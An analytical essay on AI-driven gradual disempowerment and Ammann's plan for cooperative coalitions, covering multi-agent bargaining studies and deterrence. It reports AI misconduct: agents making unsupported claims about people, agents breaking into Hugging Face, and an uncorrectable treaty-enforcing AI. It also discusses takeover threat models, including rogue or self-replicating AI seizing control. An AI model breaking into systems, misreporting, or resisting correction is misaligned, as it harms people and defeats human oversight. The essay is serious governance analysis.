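Kulveit and colleagues argue that aligning each AI system with its designers' intentions would not be enough, because every system could do as instructed while society as a whole moved away from what people want. Duvenaud still calls AI that is truly on its users' side the biggest reason for hope, because it could warn them and help them organise.

He gives two reasons why this might fail. People can all see a bad outcome coming, such as a war, and still be unable to coordinate against it. Governments also might not let the public have fully faithful AI, since it could help people organise a very effective protest. Officials would then have AI that does whatever they ask, while everyone else would have a restricted version.

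In a comment under *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a co-author said the answer depends on whether collective action problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. In these problems, everyone would gain from restraint, but each party gains by defecting. The co-author gave the example of several local governments in an arms race, each with a brilliant AI diplomat, and wasn't certain whether the diplomats would negotiate peace or race to make irrevocable threats.

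Tom Davidson makes the best counterargument in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that even if human labour becomes worthless, people will by default still own the capital, and faithful AI can invest it for them as well as any rival could. He expects this to produce extreme inequality among humans, but humans would still hold power. He also doubts that the few dozen people who run the leading AI companies and the dominant states would compete until they lost control themselves, since truthful AI advisers could warn them. He guesses that all humans losing power despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

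Kulveit replied that property is secure only as long as a state enforces it, so income from capital leaves people more dependent on the state. He also expects an institution's AI to serve the institution, whoever is nominally in charge. He pointed out that British officials still collect taxes in the King's name, but the King no longer has much say in how they use the money. Another commenter objected that British kings lost their powers through something closer to a takeover than a subtle process. Charles I was beheaded, and later kings gave way partly because they had seen what happened to others.

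Part of the dispute is about the word "alignment". Kulveit agrees that AI that carried out the considered wishes of all humanity would solve the problem, but he uses "alignment" to mean only that AI does roughly what its developer wants. Davidson said that even under this weaker definition he would worry much less about gradual disempowerment than about power-seeking AI, so they also disagree about the facts.

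Davidson seems right that the paper does not explain how the most powerful people would lose control. Its argument is much stronger for everyone else, and Davidson accepts that market competition could disempower most people without anyone plotting it. Whether a small elite remains in charge may make little difference to someone who lives on wages and owns no shares, but it matters a great deal for the remedy, because restraining an elite is a different task from restraining competition among many.

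### Would people resist?

Petr Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks gradual scenarios leave out most of what societies do when a technology threatens them. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) lists social mechanisms that could redirect AI. People act on their interpretation of events, as when a rumour causes a run on a sound bank. They organise, and their opponents organise against them. Countries with different institutions adopt AI at different speeds, and individuals may grow attached to AI or rebel against it. Jedlička's "social singularity" is the point at which the expectation of very advanced AI is enough to provoke a response that changes how AI develops.

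Jedlička is too harsh when he claims that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse. They discuss strikes, boycotts, protests and regulation, and use their argument about shifted burdens to try to explain why corrective feedback might fail. They also consider countries that hold back from AI, and fear that the most powerful economies would then be those whose people had lost the most influence. Jedlička suggests that the European Union may absorb the shock better than others, but he doesn't address this concern about competition.

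Still, the objection exposes a gap in the 2025 paper, which doesn't explain when early resistance to automation would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues argue that automated security forces could shut down unrest before it becomes effective. This assumes that the automation has already happened, but workers have the most leverage earlier, while employers and governments still need them. Screenwriters, for example, demanded rules on AI during their 2023 strike.

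Jedlička's paper gives good reasons to expect unrest to disrupt the gradual scenarios, but his historical cases don't show that unrest usually leads to a better outcome. He acknowledges that the direct impact of the Luddites, who broke textile machines in 1811 and 1812, was often short-lived, and that a suppressed revolt can strengthen the existing order. He also allows that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest interrupts them.

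Cowen expects checks and balances to last because he sees no argument that the world's AI systems would collude against humans. But the process Kulveit and colleagues describe is driven by competition and doesn't require collusion. Matthew Barnett suggested, in a comment on Kulveit's 2025 forum post about the paper, that a gradual and peaceful loss of human power might be good from an impartial point of view. The aristocracy declined with industrialisation, and few people regret it. But former aristocrats could still work and vote in the new society, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that people would lose both of these sources of influence.

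### Measurements and remedies

Kulveit and colleagues want researchers to measure AI's share of GDP separately from those of labour and capital, along with the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes and how much it spends without supervision. For culture, they suggest tracking what share of widely consumed content people create and how deep human relationships with AI become. For politics, they suggest tracking AI's role in courts and security forces, and the complexity of legislation as a rough guide to whether people can understand it. They also want early warnings of feedback loops between these areas, such as growing use of AI in lobbying. None of these measures has an obvious danger level, and Kulveit and colleagues list finding the thresholds as an open problem.

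Their proposed limits on AI include mandatory human oversight of critical decisions, restrictions on AI owning assets, and progressive taxes on AI revenue to support people and subsidise their participation. They expect such limits to be mostly stopgaps, because firms have more reason to evade a rule the more it reduces their profits, and a country that adopts it alone may fall behind. To strengthen human influence directly, they suggest faster and more representative democratic procedures, AI delegates that argue for individuals' interests, and better forecasting tools. They also call for research into "ecosystem alignment", which means keeping a society of people and AI systems responsive to human values. They admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the loss of human influence.

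The taxes are open to the paper's own warning about shifted burdens, since people who live on state payments depend on the state's goodwill. To avoid this, Davidson proposes that the government use AI taxes to give everyone some capital, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their income would then not depend on a new political decision every year. This would help if the main danger is that governments stop paying, but it would help less if they stop respecting property, which is the possibility Kulveit raised.

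## How does Ammann propose to avoid both domination and erosion?

On 19 January 2026, Ammann published *Gradual Paths to Collective Flourishing*, which sketches the kind of plan that *Gradual Disempowerment* lacked. The byline lists Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, as co-author, and Ammann thanks it as a "thinking partner, editor, and co-drafter". She calls the essay an early draft and says she would normally have worked on it longer, but time was short.

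Ammann's plan has to avoid both unilateral domination and competitive erosion. In unilateral domination, one actor or tight coalition gets far enough ahead to seize humanity's collective ability to steer and impose its will on everyone else. The actor could be a misaligned AI, as in an agent-centric threat model, or a group of people who use AI to take power. In competitive erosion, nobody dominates, but competition wears away human values and control, along with the collective ability to steer. Ammann's example is gradual disempowerment.

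A remedy for one danger can easily make the other worse. A world authority strong enough to stop a race between AI companies might itself dominate, while splitting power among many rivals gives each more reason to cut corners. Ammann is seriously worried about both dangers. She had discussed them twelve days earlier on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), whose subtitle calls them "domination and chaos".

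Ammann assumes that AI will improve quickly but without a single great leap for at least a handful of years, and that several rivals will remain competitive over that period. She expects the competition to last because at least three companies take turns at having the best model and developers who publish their models keep catching up. She admits that she can't rule out a fast takeoff, in which AI abilities improve too quickly for people to respond, and that her plan "may not help much" if one happens soon.

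### Making agreements cheaper

Ammann wants people and AI systems to form coalitions whose members can easily reach Pareto-improving agreements, which make at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Many such agreements never happen because arranging them costs more than they are worth. Economists call these transaction costs, an idea that goes back to Ronald Coase. Ammann credits Seb Krier of Google DeepMind with the suggestion that AI could cut these costs on a huge scale, which he set out in a personal capacity in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*.

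Suppose a baker works at night and sleeps during the day, next to a data centre that tests its backup generators every afternoon. The noise is as bad for her as losing £5,000 a year. The company could run the tests at night for an extra £2,000 a year, and nobody else lives close enough to hear them. If she paid the company anything between those two amounts to move the tests, both would gain, by £3,000 in total. But if surveys, lawyers and meetings cost £4,000, they won't make the deal.

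Ammann divides transaction costs into four kinds, and this deal involves all of them. Information costs come from finding out what is happening and what would happen under different arrangements. The baker may not know what wakes her or that the tests could be moved. She could learn this from shared sensor records, and Ammann also proposes common databases of knowledge, prediction markets and ways to compute with private data without revealing it. A reader pointed out that people also need help finding others to make a deal with. Ammann agreed and counted this as an information cost.

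Deliberation costs come from working out what one wants. An AI advocate, an agent that represents one person or group, might ask the baker whether she needs silence all day or just six unbroken hours, and what she would pay for them. Deliberation is harder for the company, and much harder for a country, because many people have to agree on one position. Ammann wants tools that help individuals reflect and groups deliberate.

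Bargaining costs arise because the two sides have different interests and may hide them. Suppose a program asks each side for its limit and sets the price halfway between the two. If both are honest, the baker pays £3,500. If she claims that £3,000 is her limit, she pays only £2,500. But if the company also exaggerates and asks for at least £4,000, the program finds no acceptable price and the deal fails. Ammann wants protocols that give nobody a reason to misrepresent their interests. AI can reduce bargaining costs, but it can't always remove them. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that when two parties keep their limits private and don't know whether a deal is worthwhile, no voluntary procedure can secure every worthwhile deal without an outside subsidy.

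Finally, the deal has monitoring and enforcement costs. The baker won't pay unless she trusts the company to keep its word. A tamper-evident microphone on the fence could record any daytime test, and software could release her payment after each month without one. Ammann would build this kind of trust from secure hardware, reliable sensors and computations that others can verify.

All four stages also require scalable oversight, meaning methods that give people good reason to trust AI work they can't fully check. Otherwise, the baker has to negotiate without an advocate or rely on one that may have misunderstood her.

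*The Coasean Singularity*, a chapter by economists, also predicts that AI agents will reduce transaction costs dramatically. It adds that firms will design these agents and make money from them. This could be a problem for the plan, because the baker's agent may not bargain hard if its maker earns a commission from the data centre. Obadia's (2026) programme thesis for ARIA describes AI agents as "our faithful representatives", but it isn't independent support, since Obadia's ideas also influenced Ammann's essay.

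### Alice and Bob

The baker's deal raises the question of whether it is fair that she pays. If she had a legal right to quiet, the company would have to move its tests at its own expense. The tests move to the night in both cases, but who pays depends on who starts with the legal right. Ammann acknowledges that efficient bargaining does not guarantee a fair result, and that people who start with more typically gain more.

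Ammann gives an example in which Alice starts with 2 resources, Bob starts with 1, and both amounts double every year. Bob will therefore have next year what Alice has now, and Ammann suggests that one could see him as getting the same things a year late. But the gap between them also doubles every year, from 1 at the start to 1,024 after ten years. She thinks such inequality "may be acceptable" if everyone's resources reliably grow like this and the total becomes enormously larger.

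Getting everything a year after Alice seems fine for medicine or housing, where Bob mainly cares how much he has. It seems worse for things in fixed supply, such as land, because Alice can outbid him every year. The same is true of political influence if money can buy it. In a conflict, a year's lead might be enough for Alice to dominate him.

The example also depends on equal growth rates. If Alice's larger fortune buys better AI, so that her resources grow 2.5-fold each year while Bob's still double, he will be more than four years behind her after a decade. His share of their combined resources will have fallen from a third to about 5%. A reader of Krier's essay similarly worried on the Cosmos Institute blog that a world of contracts might favour the rich, who would have better agents. The reader thought AI agents might differ in intelligence much more than people do.

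Someone who starts with nothing would still have nothing after any number of doublings, and many people could be close to that position once AI can do their work. One of Ammann's readers complained that she had not accounted for the "intelligence curse", a version of the rentier-state argument in which AI takes the place of oil. Easier bargaining helps people use whatever bargaining power they have, but doesn't give them any. The plan would therefore need something like Davidson's proposal to give everyone capital, or political rights that don't depend on being useful.

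### Can AI advocates work together?

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, tested a situation close to the one Ammann imagines. They compared a single AI coordinator serving a group of users with teams in which each user had their own agent. The users shared a limited resource, and their requests conflicted but still allowed sensible compromises. The study used five models and 77 scenarios in four simulated settings: a computing budget, a queue of software changes, a clinic's calendar, and shared orders and bookings.

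Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings. In the computing setting, the researchers scored the value of the finished work against the best possible result. Claude Opus 5 reached 64% as a coordinator, 30% as a team whose agents could message one another, and 7% as a team without messages. Larger teams were also less active. The share of Claude Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen, although the scenarios differed between team sizes.

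In the bookings setting, one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, and the coordinator honoured it about twice as often as the teams did. Other agents almost always sent the request to the agent that placed the order, but it entered that agent's working context in only 47% to 67% of cases. In most of the Claude teams' runs, agents also made claims about people that their information didn't support, according to an AI judge that the researchers had not checked against human judgments.

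More communication didn't always help. When clinic agents could read shared patient notes but not send messages, Opus 5 booked urgent patients in time and rebooked the patients they displaced in 81% of cases, compared with 70% when the agents could message one another.

These results raise doubts about a plan that relies on AI advocates to make bargaining easier. The conflicts were mild, yet the agents often failed to find or carry out a good compromise. But Ammann writes that advocates alone are not enough, and the agents in the study had little of the infrastructure she wants. They could send messages and, in some settings, read shared notes, but their promises to each other were not binding.

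Paliskara and colleagues also tested remedies, and some of the results support Ammann's emphasis on infrastructure. In the bookings setting, they reran failed Claude episodes with a rule that stopped an agent from placing an order until it had read its messages. With the rule, 73% of the failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when they were rerun without it. Clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 clinic teams from 71% to 95%, above the coordinator's 84%. A team leader helped a lot with the computing budget, but restricting checkout to a leader did almost nothing for bookings. The remedies were specific to each setting, and the researchers warn that nobody may be able to impose them when agents meet in the real world.

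*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) found that a much simpler aid, giving each agent in a group a different number, helped some models. Groups of nine agents had to divide themselves between shared resources to complete eight jobs. Different numbers raised the average for a model called Sol from 6.0 completed jobs to 7.25, while giving all nine agents the same number lowered it to 5.1. Gemini also improved with different numbers, but Haiku agents all chose the same resource whatever the researchers did.

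Replacing the advocates with one coordinator would not solve Ammann's problem. In the computing setting, the researchers decided how much each job was worth. A single AI that decided this for a whole society would be close to unilateral domination, even if it did so efficiently.

### Would it pay to attack the coalition?

Ammann wants coalitions to spend part of what they gain from cooperation on resilience. Her talk *Building Resilience for the Age of Intelligence* describes resilience as society's ability to prevent, mitigate, learn from and adapt to harmful events. Her essay suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, detecting new diseases early, securing software and robots, and tracking where information comes from. Markets provide too little resilience because people benefit from it whether or not they pay. The Future of Life Institute connects the plan to Ammann's work at ARIA and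 lists separate chapters of the podcast episode on formal guarantees and on computer systems that favour defenders. If a program is proven to lack a whole class of flaws, its defenders don't have to find those flaws before attackers do.

Her argument for deterrence comes down to a comparison. Let V be what an attacker would gain by seizing control, p its chance of success, C the cost of attacking and J what it would gain by joining the coalition. A self-interested actor attacks if

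p × V − C > J

Suppose an actor could seize resources worth 100 (V) with a 50% chance of success (p), would use up 20 in the attack (C), and would gain 40 by joining the coalition (J). Attacking is then worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = 30, so joining is better. Resilience lowers p and raises C, while prosperity raises J but also raises V. If V and J both double and nothing else changes, attacking and joining are worth 80 each, so the coalition has to keep strengthening its defences as it grows richer. An actor with a decisive advantage, for whom p is close to 1 and C is close to 0, would gain more by taking everything than by accepting a share. Ammann accepts that such an actor would defeat the plan.

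All this spending could put the coalition at a disadvantage against rivals that skip it. RAND, a research organisation, argues that resilience may instead become a strategic advantage for firms and countries if damaging AI incidents grow more common. This supports Ammann's hope that they can invest in safety and still compete, though it is a forecast.

The plan also requires defence to use few enough resources to leave some for the things that make life worth living. Ammann guesses that the world favours defenders, because in a vast universe an ambitious actor could do better by expanding elsewhere than by fighting over Earth. She calls this an empirical question. If attackers have the advantage, she writes, "there may not be much anyone can do", so people should act as though defence can win.

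Her reason for optimism concerns whether anyone would want to attack, not whether an attack would succeed. It also applies poorly to the next several years, which she considers especially critical, because a company or an early rogue AI that needs chips and electricity now can't get them from another solar system.

A reader asked what Ammann would do if she became convinced that attackers had the advantage. One reply, drawing on the technologist Eric Drexler, was that better verification would let countries prove that what they were building was purely defensive. They could then build more defences without alarming one another, even if each attack cost less than the defence against it. Where no affordable defence exists, they might have to jointly ban the technology or centralise authority over it, though centralising authority would bring back the risk of domination.

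Another reader objected that algae grow into whatever water they can reach, including contested water, even when there is open water elsewhere. If AI systems copy themselves freely, selection pressure could favour the ones that take everything, even if most would rather avoid a fight. Ammann's point about the size of the universe doesn't address this objection. Her argument for strong defences is a better reply, because defences, if they hold, stop a replicator without anyone having to persuade it.

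### Why would stronger AI systems cooperate?

Ammann thinks that alignment is necessary but not sufficient for stable coalitions with AI. She suggests that a capable AI would have a reason to cooperate besides the gains from trade and the losses it would risk by attacking, because it would face its own alignment problem. A more powerful successor might not share its goals, so the AI might prefer to improve its tools and cooperate with others instead of building one. This is plausible, but people face the same problem and are building more capable systems anyway, partly because their rivals are. Competing AI systems might do the same.

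She also cites several other reasons from the researcher Beren Millidge. An AI might value humans for historical or sentimental reasons, or treat them well to show other AI systems that it is a good partner. Keeping humans around would take very little of an advanced civilisation's resources, and existing property rights might be a convenient set of rules for AI systems to agree on. Most of these reasons would keep people alive without necessarily giving them any say in what happens.

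Much therefore depends on alignment. Ammann wrote that if today's kind of AI remains dominant, existing methods seem able to produce powerful systems that are "essentially aligned". Events later in 2026 make this look optimistic. Paliskara and colleagues cite the incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as an example of serious harm by a group of agents with a common goal. Agents that represent competing users would have more reasons for conflict.

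One reader thought coordination would be easy once alignment was solved. They cited the *AI 2027* forecast, in which American and Chinese AI systems jointly design another AI whose overriding purpose is to enforce their treaty, whatever orders it later receives. Such an AI would make promises credible, but nobody could correct it if the treaty turned out to be a mistake.

Ammann responds to the problem of competitive erosion by arguing that coordination can itself be a winning strategy. Groups whose members are honest and respect one another can make deals that other groups can't, so competition may favour these values rather than erode them. This argument is convincing for honesty, since a firm that keeps its contracts attracts partners, but less so for looking after people who will never be able to return the favour.
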